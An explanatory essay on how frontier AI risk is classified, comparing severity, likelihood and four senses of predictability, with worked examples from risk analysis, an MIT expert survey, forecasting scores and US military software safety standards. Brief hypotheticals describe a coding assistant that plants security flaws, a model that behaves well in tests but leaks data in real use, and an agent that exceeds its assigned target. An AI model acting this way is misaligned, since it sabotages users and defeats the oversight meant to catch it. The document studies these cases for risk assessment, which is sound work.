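# Predictability and severity as separate axes in classifying frontier AI risk

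## How risk is usually classified

Risk classification means sorting possible harms into classes so that the people responsible for a system know which harms to deal with first and how much protection to require. Engineers, regulators and insurers usually judge how bad each harm would be and how likely it is. Developers and governments now apply similar schemes to the most capable AI models. A further question for these models is whether how well people can foresee a system's behaviour should be scored separately.

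Suppose a company runs two programs. One reads 40,000 invoices a year and gets 800 of them wrong, nearly always by misreading a 1 as a 7, and each mistake takes about $25 of a clerk's time to correct. The other manages the company's backups. It works without fault for years, then one night deletes all of them in a way nobody there had imagined, at a cost of $2 million. If that happens once in a hundred years on average, the two programs' failures cost the same, $20,000 a year (800 × $25 and $2 million ÷ 100).

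A manager who sees only that figure will treat the programs alike. Recording likelihood and cost separately helps, because the manager can then tell frequent small losses from a rare large one. But neither number shows that the staff know exactly how the invoice reader fails, and can employ a clerk to catch it, while they had no idea how the backup program could fail. The "once in a hundred years" estimate is also open to question, since nobody has watched the program for a century.

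### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers use a few common words more narrowly than most people do. A hazard is a source of possible harm. *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a set of teaching slides by Haugen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. Writers on AI usually add damage to rights, privacy and political institutions. Severity is how large the harm would be if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is. Likelihood is how probable or frequent analysts expect a given harm to be.

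Risk includes both severity and likelihood, which distinguishes it from hazard. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrate the difference in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* with the ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing in a rowboat but a small one to a passenger on a large liner, because the liner is a safeguard. They also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in less danger from it. For the same reason, they hold that risk is relative to the observer. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who saw no risk in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it.

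Their formal definition starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? An analyst answers with a list of scenarios, and each line of the list is a triplet. The risk R is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. The simpler and more familiar formula multiplies probability by damage and, where there are several scenarios, adds up the products. That gives the expected loss, which is how the two programs above both came to $20,000. Kaplan and Garrick think the formula misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They would rather say that risk is probability *and* consequence. If the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities from the worst one downwards, the result is a curve that gives, for any amount of damage,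 the chance of suffering at least that much. For a single loss of $1 million or more, the curve for the invoice reader stands at zero and the curve for the backup program at about 1% a year.

Even a curve is incomplete, because analysts seldom know the frequency of a rare failure. Kaplan and Garrick therefore use "frequency" for how often something would happen in repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. In a second version of the definition, they replace each pᵢ with a probability distribution over possible frequencies. An analyst of the backup program might think it 90% probable that the true frequency is once in 1,000 years and 10% probable that it is once in 11 years. The average is still about once in a hundred years, but this analyst is much less sure of the figure than someone with records of ten thousand similar programs.

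Critics of an American study of nuclear reactor accidents objected that any list of scenarios is incomplete, and Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category called "other" for the scenarios nobody had thought of. No such event had happened so far, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how much weight that fact should get. If unlisted failures arrive independently at a steady rate φ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). Ten years without a failure are therefore extremely unlikely if failures happen once a year on average (about 0.00005), but likely if they happen once a century (about 0.90). A single month without a failure is very weak evidence, because its probability is 0.92 even at the yearly rate. The ordinary definition of risk can thus include unforeseen scenarios, but analysts have to estimate their probability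 from a record that new systems do not have.

### The risk matrix

Most organisations use a risk matrix rather than a risk curve for everyday decisions. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a risk class in each cell. The US Department of Defense included one in its system safety standard in 1984, and risk matrices have since spread to aviation, medicine, offshore engineering and many other fields. The matrix below covers one household over one year, with a typical hazard in three of its cells.

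| Likelihood | Minor (1): first aid | Serious (2): hospital treatment | Very severe (3): death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (3) | Medium: burn from a hot pan | High | High |
| Occasional (2) | Low | Medium: fall on the stairs | High |
| Rare (1) | Low | Low | Medium: house fire |

Many users number the rows and columns and multiply the two numbers. The burn then scores 3 × 1, the fall 2 × 2 and the fire 1 × 3, and all three are classed as medium. The class combines likelihood and severity, which the position in the grid records separately. In practice people handle these hazards differently, with oven gloves for the burn, a stair rail for the fall and a smoke alarm for the fire. Critics also argue that matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

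Governments classify risk in much the same way. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, a public list of the most serious risks to the country, assesses the likelihood and potential impact of each. For a destructive cyber-attack on a water company, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

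### How analysts score severity

Measuring severity requires a unit, and different kinds of harm have different units. Haugen and Rausand give a five-level scale with separate columns for people, the environment and property. Their worst level, "catastrophic", means several deaths, or the total loss of a system with major damage outside it, or environmental damage that takes more than five years to repair. One death, or a repair time of two to five years, is a "severe loss". The environmental column in effect measures irreversibility, since it ranks damage by how long recovery takes. Some other scales measure every harm in money, while others score each kind of harm and then combine the scores. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the UK register does the latter, scoring each kind of impact from 0 to 5 according to its scope, scale and duration.

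Severity labels mean different things on different scales, so comparing two ratings requires comparing their definitions first. An accident that kills 150 people is "catastrophic" on the Norwegian scale but "moderate" in the UK register. On the AI harm scale described in the next part of this section, it is "severe", one step below the top level, "catastrophic", which begins at a million deaths.

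Analysts must also decide which outcome to score, because the same hazard can end in many ways. Haugen and Rausand distinguish the worst case, which is the most harmful outcome that is physically possible regardless of likelihood, from the worst *credible* case, which is the most harmful outcome that analysts find plausible. British practice follows the second approach. UKHSA, the country's health security agency, builds a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which it describes as the worst plausible form of the risk, not a prediction of what will probably happen. A third option is to score the expected harm, which is the average over all outcomes. Only the physical worst case is independent of likelihood. Calling an outcome credible means judging that it is not too improbable, so the severity score partly reflects likelihood even before analysts score likelihood on its own axis.

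The severity of a hazard such as a gas leak is a distribution of possible outcomes, and any single figure for it reflects a choice about which part of the distribution to report. Haugen and Rausand use a leak in a process plant to explain accident scenarios. In their example, the alarm works but the shutdown system fails, and the gas catches fire. Firefighting equipment puts the fire out within about an hour, and the plant loses 20 days of production, but no one is injured. The same leak would end differently if other barriers worked or failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of 100 such leaks, 90 cause negligible losses, nine lead to a fire that costs $2 million, and one leads to an explosion that kills several people and costs $100 million. The typical leak is then harmless, and the worst credible one costs $100 million. The expected cost is $1.18 million, which matches none of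 the three outcomes, and about 85% of it comes from the single explosion.

### What 272 experts expected of AI

The largest recent attempt to rate the severity of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked experts for distributions. The study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. It recruited 272 people from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Participants rated 24 AI risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons, unemployment and AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

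For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely they thought each level was over the following five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm. "Substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, for example, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss above $100 billion, or something comparable such as a global collapse of democracy. Each expert did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they adopt practical and cost-effective protections.

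It is easy to see why the spread matters. An expert who puts 50 points on "substantial" and 50 on "severe" arrives at an average of 3.5 on the five-point scale. So does one who puts 25 points on each of the four levels from "minor" to "catastrophic", yet the first sees no chance of catastrophe and the second sees one in four. The real results have a milder form of the same pattern, here for the case without new protections:

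| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The first and third risks have nearly the same average score, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a probability of catastrophe about two-thirds higher than false information. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the intervals overlap slightly and some of the raters differed between the two risks. Risks with equal average scores also differed in the practical protections scenario, where the estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competition.

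Without new protections, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe within five years of at least 10%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, says this level would be intolerable under most established risk frameworks. However, Saeri and colleagues point out that the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The experts also disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. In addition, the "mean severity" already mixes severity with likelihood, because one of the five levels to which experts could assign points, "negligible", included no harm at all.

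One panellist justified a high rating by writing that dangerous capabilities emerge as developers scale up AI systems, which makes these capabilities "difficult to predict and control". The survey had questions on severity, who is vulnerable, who is responsible and overall concern, but none on predictability. A panellist who found a risk hard to foresee could therefore only spread their severity points more widely or move some of them towards catastrophe.

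### Capability as a stand-in for severity

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write text and computer code and, with suitable tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. Both a model's capabilities and its propensities matter for risk. A capability is something the model can do when prompted and equipped to do it, such as finding a flaw in software and writing a program that exploits it. A propensity is what the model tends to do when it is free to act in several ways. For example, a model with that skill, told to test one computer, may tend to keep to that computer or to break into the next one too. A model may have a dangerous skill but rarely use it unasked, or it may be careless in many small matters but unable to do much damage.

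Most companies that build frontier models have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links the risks of their most capable models to the safeguards they require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They did not specify whether the thresholds should measure risk itself, the computing power used to train a model, or the model's capabilities, and the companies have mostly chosen capabilities. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

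*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, calls capability an "(imperfect) proxy for risk". It explains that any estimate of likelihood for rare or unprecedented disasters depends on debatable assumptions, and an honest estimate may span too wide a range to set a clear threshold. A developer can test a capability before release without guessing how many people will try to misuse the model or how competent they will be. For harms such as those from biological weapons, capability also puts a rough ceiling on severity. If a model can give no useful help with such a weapon, it adds nothing to the harm the weapon could do; if it can guide a novice through every step, the worst credible outcome is very large.

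In the vocabulary above, though, a capability is a hazard. Getting from hazard to severity requires a scenario, with a user, a target and some safeguards that fail, so going straight from a test result to a required safeguard means assuming one. Raman and colleagues similarly write that capability thresholds do not replace estimates of risk and contain an unstated tolerance for risk. Capability is also a much better substitute for severity in the case of weapons and cyber-attacks, where more skill means more possible damage, than in the case of false information. This third risk in the table above is by definition produced inadvertently, and the harm comes from the model's errors and the trust people place in it. For such risks, Raman and colleagues suggest that assessors may have to look at propensities together with estimates of risk, because a test of what a model can do at its best does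 not measure how often it goes wrong.

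## What predictability means and how it differs from likelihood

Predictability is how well a specified observer can say in advance what a system will do or be able to do. By this definition, the invoice reader in the earlier example is predictable and the backup program is not. Many people would still call the backup program predictable because it did the same thing every night for years. The word has several meanings in writing about AI, and four of them matter for classifying models.

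### Four senses of predictability

| Sense | Who predicts | What they predict | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability foresight | A developer or outside forecaster | What a model not yet trained will be able to do | Results of earlier and smaller models; planned computing power and data |
| Run-to-run consistency | A tester or user | Whether repeated runs of the same task will agree | Earlier runs of that task |
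| Failure foresight | A user, the model itself or a separate program | Which tasks the model will fail | Features of each task; a record of past successes and failures |
| Scenario knowledge | A risk assessor, regulator or insurer | Which routes lead to harm, and how probable each one is | Incident records; analysis of the system and its uses |

Developers forecast capabilities mainly with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of existing models. As Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a language model's average error in predicting text falls steadily as its size, training data and computing power grow. A developer can therefore forecast a model's average error before building it. It is harder to forecast whether the model will be able to carry out a cyber-attack, since researchers disagree about how suddenly particular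 skills emerge.

Run-to-run consistency is the opposite of behavioural variance. A tester who gives a model the same task 20 times and gets the same answer 19 times can expect that answer on the next run. The answer may still be wrong, and the tester may have had no idea before the first run what it would be.

Zhou and colleagues are mainly concerned with foreseeing failures, and they want "predictable AI" to become its own research field. They describe a program that used the features of data-formatting tasks to predict whether GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would get each one right. Refusing every task with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of GPT-3's failures but also lost 1.5% of its correct answers. People's ratings of a question's difficulty are also a good guide to whether language models will answer it correctly, but people often fail to use this to spot errors.

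Scenario knowledge is how well assessors can fill in the list of triplets (scenario, probability and consequence) in Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk. It is high when they can list nearly all the scenarios and have good grounds for the probabilities, and low when scenarios they haven't listed may account for most of the danger.

### How to score a forecaster

To compare systems, assessors need a measure. Zhou and colleagues define the unpredictability Q of a system as the average penalty that the best forecaster in a stated group would incur:

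Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], over all forecasters p̂ in the group F

Here v is what happens, S is a rule that penalises bad forecasts, and F is the set of forecasters that a given amount of data and computing power allows. S should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the lowest average penalty by reporting the probability they believe.

The best-known rule of this kind comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau after half a century of dispute about how to grade weather forecasts. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the version for events that either happen or do not:

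Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

where fₜ is the forecast probability and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers "50%" every time scores 0.25.

Suppose that a model transcribes 100 pages, of which 60 are printed and 40 handwritten. It gets 54 of the printed pages and 16 of the handwritten ones right, so its overall success rate, or base rate, is 70%. Three people forecast its success on each page:

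| Forecaster | Printed pages | Handwritten pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Also knows how the two kinds of page differ | 90% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Knows that they differ, but exaggerates | 100% | 0% | 0.22 |

For the forecaster in the middle row, each correct printed page adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each incorrect one adds 0.81. Each handwritten page adds 0.36 when correct and 0.16 when incorrect. The total is 15, or 0.15 per page. This forecaster has noticed the same pattern but is overconfident, and so scores slightly worse than someone who hasn't noticed it.

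A general definition of predictability follows from this comparison: it is how much better the best available forecaster does than the base rate, under a proper scoring rule. With the Brier score,

predictability = 1 − B / B₀

where B is the best available forecaster's score and B₀ the score from the base rate alone. If nobody can improve on the forecaster in the middle row, the transcription model's predictability is 1 − 0.15/0.21, or about 0.29. The scale runs from 0, where nobody can beat the base rate, to 1, where somebody foresees every result.

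This relative scale differs from Q, which is B on its own, and the difference is large for rare failures. If a system fails at random in one task out of 1,000, predicting the base rate every time gives a Brier score of about 0.001. On Q the system looks almost perfectly predictable, although nobody can tell which task will fail. On the relative scale its predictability is zero, which is the more useful result if the failure could be a disaster. The relative scale doesn't work for a system that always fails, because B₀ is already zero and can't be improved on. On Q, that system correctly counts as fully predictable.

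One example of the measure comes from the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. Zhou and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.248 for forecasts based on the overall success rate. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and adding all the task features lowered it to 0.148, which makes the agents' predictability about 0.40. Most of the improvement came from knowing which agent was playing. Forecasts based on the agent and only three task features, including the reward's size and distance, did almost as well (0.154).

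### Why likelihood is a different quantity

Likelihood is a single overall figure for a harm, and predictability is how much forecasters can improve on that figure in individual cases. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with six imaginary self-driving cars that have the same average performance, 62.5%. Car A's results depend on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. Forecasters need to know both to predict the results of cars C and D, and even knowing both helps little with cars E and F. A risk matrix would put all six cars in the same likelihood row. But the owner of car A can take the train when the route is winding, while the owner of car E has little basis for deciding which trips to avoid.

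A fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six, and no forecaster can predict a single throw better than those odds allow. Over 6,000 throws, however, the number of sixes will fall between 943 and 1,057 about 95% of the time. A casino can plan its finances around that range without predicting any single throw. Whether a die is unpredictable therefore depends on whether the forecast is about one throw or the frequency over many.

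The economist Frank Knight made the casino's position central to his theory of business in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He describes a champagne producer who cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows what proportion will. The producer can therefore treat breakages as a fixed cost, like wages, and add them to the price. Fire insurance likewise turns building owners' losses into a fixed cost. Knight calls such measurable cases "risk". He reserves "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can collect a group of similar cases and count the outcomes, and people have to rely on judgement instead. In the terms of the table above, the champagne producer has no failure foresight but excellent scenario knowledge.

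Knight also imagines two people drawing from an urn of red and black balls. Only one knows that three in four are red, so the other has to bet as if the chances were equal. If they draw many times and put each ball back, forecasting a 50% chance of red gives an average Brier score of 0.25, and forecasting 75% gives 0.1875. The difference of 0.0625 comes from epistemic uncertainty, which looking inside the urn would remove. The remaining 0.1875 comes from chance, and no evidence about the urn's contents will reduce it.

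In *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2025) use "severe uncertainty" for cases where assessors do not know the possible outcomes or cannot give them probabilities. Their example is a user who tricks a language model into writing malicious software. Developers can easily foresee that someone will try this, but before a large-scale release they have no basis for saying how often it will work or how many people it will affect. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) goes further and argues that the probability and impact of harm from some AI technologies are incalculable, so "risk" is the wrong word for them.

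"Incalculable" is probably too strong. Knight thought the difference was one of degree, and once a model is widely used, records of its use begin to provide the missing frequencies, at least for familiar kinds of misuse. Knight also conceded that in an isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether a probability is based on records or opinion, because the person has to act on some figure either way. The experts in the MIT study likewise gave percentages for catastrophes without precedent. But developers and regulators seldom face an isolated decision. They can wait, run more tests or release a model to a few users first, and those choices depend partly on whether a 1% estimate comes from 10,000 past cases or from a hunch. For this reason, some safety fields grade the strength of the knowledge behind a probability.

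### Reliability, control and alignment

Reliability is how often a system does what its users want. A system that always fails is completely unreliable but, as Zhou and colleagues note, completely predictable. A more reliable system can also be less predictable. In the Animal-AI contest, an agent called Sparklemotion succeeded more often than one called Juohmaru, but forecasters were much worse at telling when Sparklemotion would succeed. Juohmaru could be the better choice for some purposes, since its users would know when not to use it.

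A system is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves actually want. A coding assistant that plants the same security flaw in every payment program it writes is badly misaligned but predictable, because its behavioural variance is zero and anyone who knows about the habit can foresee each act of sabotage. A company that knows about the flaw can remove it or stop using the assistant, but this foresight does not improve the assistant's aims.

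Controllability means that people can stop a system, reject its decisions and correct it. Neither predictability nor controllability guarantees the other. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot delay it, and anyone can unplug a random number generator without being able to predict its output. The two properties are related in practice, because a supervisor who cannot tell when a system is about to fail does not know when to step in. Zhou and colleagues quote other researchers who call predictability a prerequisite for effective human control.

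The hardest case is a model that behaves well in every test and differently in use. Such a model might leak no confidential data in 1,000 test runs, then leak some in 20% of real tasks. A forecaster who relied on the tests and gave a leak no chance would get a Brier score of 0.20 on the real tasks, worse than the 0.16 for someone who knew only the real rate. Low variance in testing would not help because the tests poorly represented real use. Someone who knew what triggered the leaks might foresee nearly all of them, so the model could be predictable to that person but not to its testers. Any figure for predictability therefore depends on the forecaster's evidence and the cases that assessors use for scoring.

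### Predicting the result without the steps

Nobody who plays worse than a strong chess engine can reliably foresee its moves, but almost anyone can foresee that it will win. In the blog post *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) admits that he cannot tell Garry Kasparov's next move from an ordinary grandmaster's. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a forecast about how the game will end. Similarly, when a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know, the visitor cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict the arrival.

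To make this prediction, the visitor needs to know that the friend wants to get to the airport, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. One reader replied under the post that there is nothing mysterious about this, since every control system works this way. A thermostat set to 20°C makes the temperature of a room predictable, but when the heating comes on depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reply is right that this kind of prediction does not require intelligence. It does require knowing the goal, which is easy with a thermostat because somebody set the dial.

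Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, shows that the same forecast of actions can accompany opposite forecasts of the result. An ordinary player faces Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in the 1990s, and assigns a probability to each legal move before the program's turn. An imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The player has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move from Deep Blue should worry the player, because the program has probably found something the player missed, while an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

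A score for the predictability of single actions would thus rate a champion and a bungler alike. For classifying risk, the result usually matters more than the steps, and assessors can still predict the result if they know what a competent system is trying to achieve. They have to infer a frontier model's goal from its behaviour, and if they infer it wrongly, the model's competence makes the outcome worse, just as skill helps a driver who wants to rob a passenger reach the destination he intends.

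### Can anyone predict a more intelligent system?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that full prediction is impossible in principle for a superintelligence, a system more intelligent than any person. By unpredictability, Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, means that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions that a system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof runs as follows:

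1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Anyone who can predict those decisions can also make them.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof starts by supposing perfect prediction, so it can establish at most that no human can predict every decision. A human might still predict nearly all of them. In terms of the Brier score, where zero is perfect, the proof shows only that the best human forecaster scores above zero, and that score could be 0.001. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can be better than random, and cites research on simple simulated worlds where the large-scale pattern is predictable even though the details can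 only be found by running the simulation.

A person who can work out each of a system's decisions unaided, in time to act on it, can also make those decisions. The same is not true of someone who predicts a program by running an identical copy on the same input, because the copy computes the decisions. Zhou and colleagues point out that if F includes every computable forecaster, a fully deterministic system has an unpredictability of zero. This is compatible with Yampolskiy's claim, because his forecaster is a human mind and theirs may be any program. A copy helps only if the forecaster knows the input in advance, which is seldom true of a deployed system.

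The premise that making the same decisions implies equal intelligence is doubtful for any limited set of decisions. A child can predict that a superintelligence will answer "56" when asked for 7 × 8. Arbital makes the same exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best possible play. The premise is plausible only if it covers every decision a superintelligence might make in any domain.

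The last premise is true by definition, but it restricts the argument to systems that surpass everyone. The argument doesn't cover a system that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and it gives no way to rank two such systems. Yampolskiy suggests using the gap in intelligence between forecaster and system as a rough guide to how much the system will surprise the forecaster, but this fails for a die, which has no intelligence and whose rolls still surprise everyone.

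Yampolskiy's argument supports a narrow conclusion, that no unaided person can foresee every action of a system that outthinks people in every field. It does not support his much broader claim that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", because people can sometimes rule out a harmful result without foreseeing the steps. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. Whether similar limits on what a system can affect would hold for a superintelligence is a question about controllability. Yampolskiy treats unpredictability as one part of that larger problem in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

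### Why a single score is undefined

Suppose an assessor rates the unpredictability of a new coding agent from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Before training the agent, the developer forecast its main test result to within two points, which suggests a 1 for capability foresight. Repeated runs of the same task give different results fairly often, so run-to-run consistency gets a 3. Nobody can predict which tasks the agent will get wrong, so failure foresight gets a 4. Scenario knowledge gets a 5 because nobody has let thousands of copies of such an agent work together on one network.

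The average is 3.25, which would not help people choose safeguards. If consistency is poor, they could run each task several times and compare the results. If failure foresight is poor, a person would have to check all the agent's work, since nobody knows which parts to skip. If scenario knowledge is poor, they have reason to start with a small release and collect incident reports. Another assessor who took "unpredictability" to mean only poor capability foresight could rate the same agent 1 and be equally correct. A scheme's unpredictability score has no definite meaning until the scheme specifies which of the four senses it uses.

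## What other safety fields score beside severity

Long before anyone built a frontier model, safety engineers had to classify hazards whose likelihood they could not estimate. Some replaced likelihood with a different score, and others kept likelihood but also graded how much they knew. Only some of their schemes score predictability in any of its four senses.

### Why the US military does not estimate software failure rates

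Contractors that build weapons, vehicles and other equipment for the US armed forces follow the Department of Defense's safety standard, *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. For most hazards, they use an ordinary risk matrix. The worst of its four severity levels, "catastrophic", covers accidents that could kill or permanently disable someone, do significant and irreversible damage to the environment, or cost at least $10 million. A catastrophic accident is a serious risk if it is "remote" (unlikely but possible during the equipment's life) and a medium risk if it is "improbable", which usually means less than one chance in a million.

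The Department treats software differently, holding that historical data cannot be used to estimate the probability that a software function will fail, because most software is written for a single application. An engineer can run 10,000 identical valves and count how many break, but copies of a program do not wear out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) draws the same distinction. Hardware parts fail at random, and analysts can measure those failures, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and recur until someone changes it.

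Whitford (2015), in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, gives an example from a weapon's control program with two parts that run at the same time. One part checks that the weapon is not shut down, then waits for its turn to change the weapon's state. During the wait, the other part detects a critical fault and sets the state to "shutdown". The first part then gets its turn and sets the state to "launch" without checking again. Every copy of the program has this flaw, but it does harm only when a fault is detected during the wait. How often that happens depends on the program's surroundings, so nobody can determine it from the program alone. The simple repair is to have the first part check after it gets its turn.

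Testing does not fill the gap. *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial* (Whitford, 2015) quotes an interview in which the software engineer Watts Humphrey recalls asking Microsoft staff what share of all the possibilities an exhaustive test of a large program would cover. They guessed about 1%, which Humphrey thought was too high by several orders of magnitude.

Engineers disagree about whether software has a usable failure rate. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) note in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* that some analysts calculate failure probabilities for software so that they can combine them with those for hardware. Engineers can also count the past failures of a program that has run unchanged on a million machines. The Department's position is strongest for new, specialised software, which is what its contractors mostly write.

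### Severity crossed with control

In place of probability, the Department scores how much control the software has over hardware that could hurt someone. Each cell of its matrix contains a "software criticality index" from 1 (most demanding) to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: the software controls the hardware, and no planned safeguard can detect a failure and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
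| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant and fault-tolerant: someone or something else must complete the command, or several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not require the operator to act | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
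| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how closely engineers must examine the software. The Department calls this the "level of rigor":

| Index | Required work | Risk to record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse the requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
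| 3 | Analyse the requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Run safety tests | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

The worse the possible accident and the less anyone else can do about a failure, the more deeply engineers must examine the program. However, the rows for autonomous and semi-autonomous software differ only in the "critical" column, so giving an operator time to prevent a death does not reduce the required work, while adding enough independent safeguards to reach category 3 does.

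The Department of Defense warns that this matrix "is not an assessment of risk". The index sets how much evidence engineers should collect. If the work for index 1 is incomplete, the contractor must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the project's manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. Missing evidence is enough to put the risk in the top class, even if nobody has shown that the program is likely to fail. This is a useful precedent for any system whose failures nobody can yet foresee.

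The 2012 edition is still in use with one amendment. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the Department issued Change 1 in September 2023 to address harm to civilians. Meanwhile, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise it as 882F, adopt a non-government standard or cancel it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the current version, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cites it in a safety supplement issued on 1 May.

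### One braking function in two designs

Suppose a carmaker wants software to apply the brakes at full force when a crash is imminent. In the first design, the software monitors the road by radar and brakes by itself if the driver does nothing. In the second, it acts only after the driver stamps on the pedal, adding the force that most people fail to apply. A failure could kill someone in either car, so the severity is catastrophic in both.

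Tran and colleagues put automatic emergency braking in category 1, because it acts without the driver and nothing else is ready to brake if it misses an obstacle. They put the driver-started version in category 3, because the driver must start it and can still brake if it fails. The matrix then gives the automatic version index 1 and the driver-started version index 2, so the carmaker must analyse the code line by line for the first but can stop at the design documents for the second.

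The braking code could be identical in both cars, and equally predictable, with only the driver's role differing. If one car had both functions and they shared that code, Tran and colleagues would give the code the category of its most autonomous use.

The second car's classification also depends on which failure the analysts consider. If the software does nothing, the driver's own braking still slows the car. If the software treats a light touch of the pedal as an emergency and brakes fully on a motorway, the driver has not agreed to that and may have no time to undo it. Whitford lists nine ways for a function to fail, including acting when it should not, acting too late and being unable to stop, and notes that the control category may differ between them.

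The control category does not measure predictability in any of the four senses. Two programs can have the same category even if testers can foresee every failure of one and none of the other. The category is indirectly linked to scenario knowledge, because only a *predetermined* response to a failure counts as a safeguard, and engineers cannot plan a response to a failure they have not thought of. Whitford therefore asks anyone who claims category 2 to document how the system detects each failure and which independent mechanism deals with it. The definition of category 1 also mentions complex software with many interacting parts. Complexity makes behaviour harder to foresee, but it is different from control, and the Department does not explain how to classify a very simple program that has complete control.

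### How assessors come to disagree

Tran and colleagues searched the standard, its handbooks and ten years of research for instructions on choosing a category and found almost none. They propose assuming that every function is autonomous, which puts it in category 1, and moving it to a less demanding category only when the design clearly fits that category's description. Anyone who wants less scrutiny would then have to justify it.

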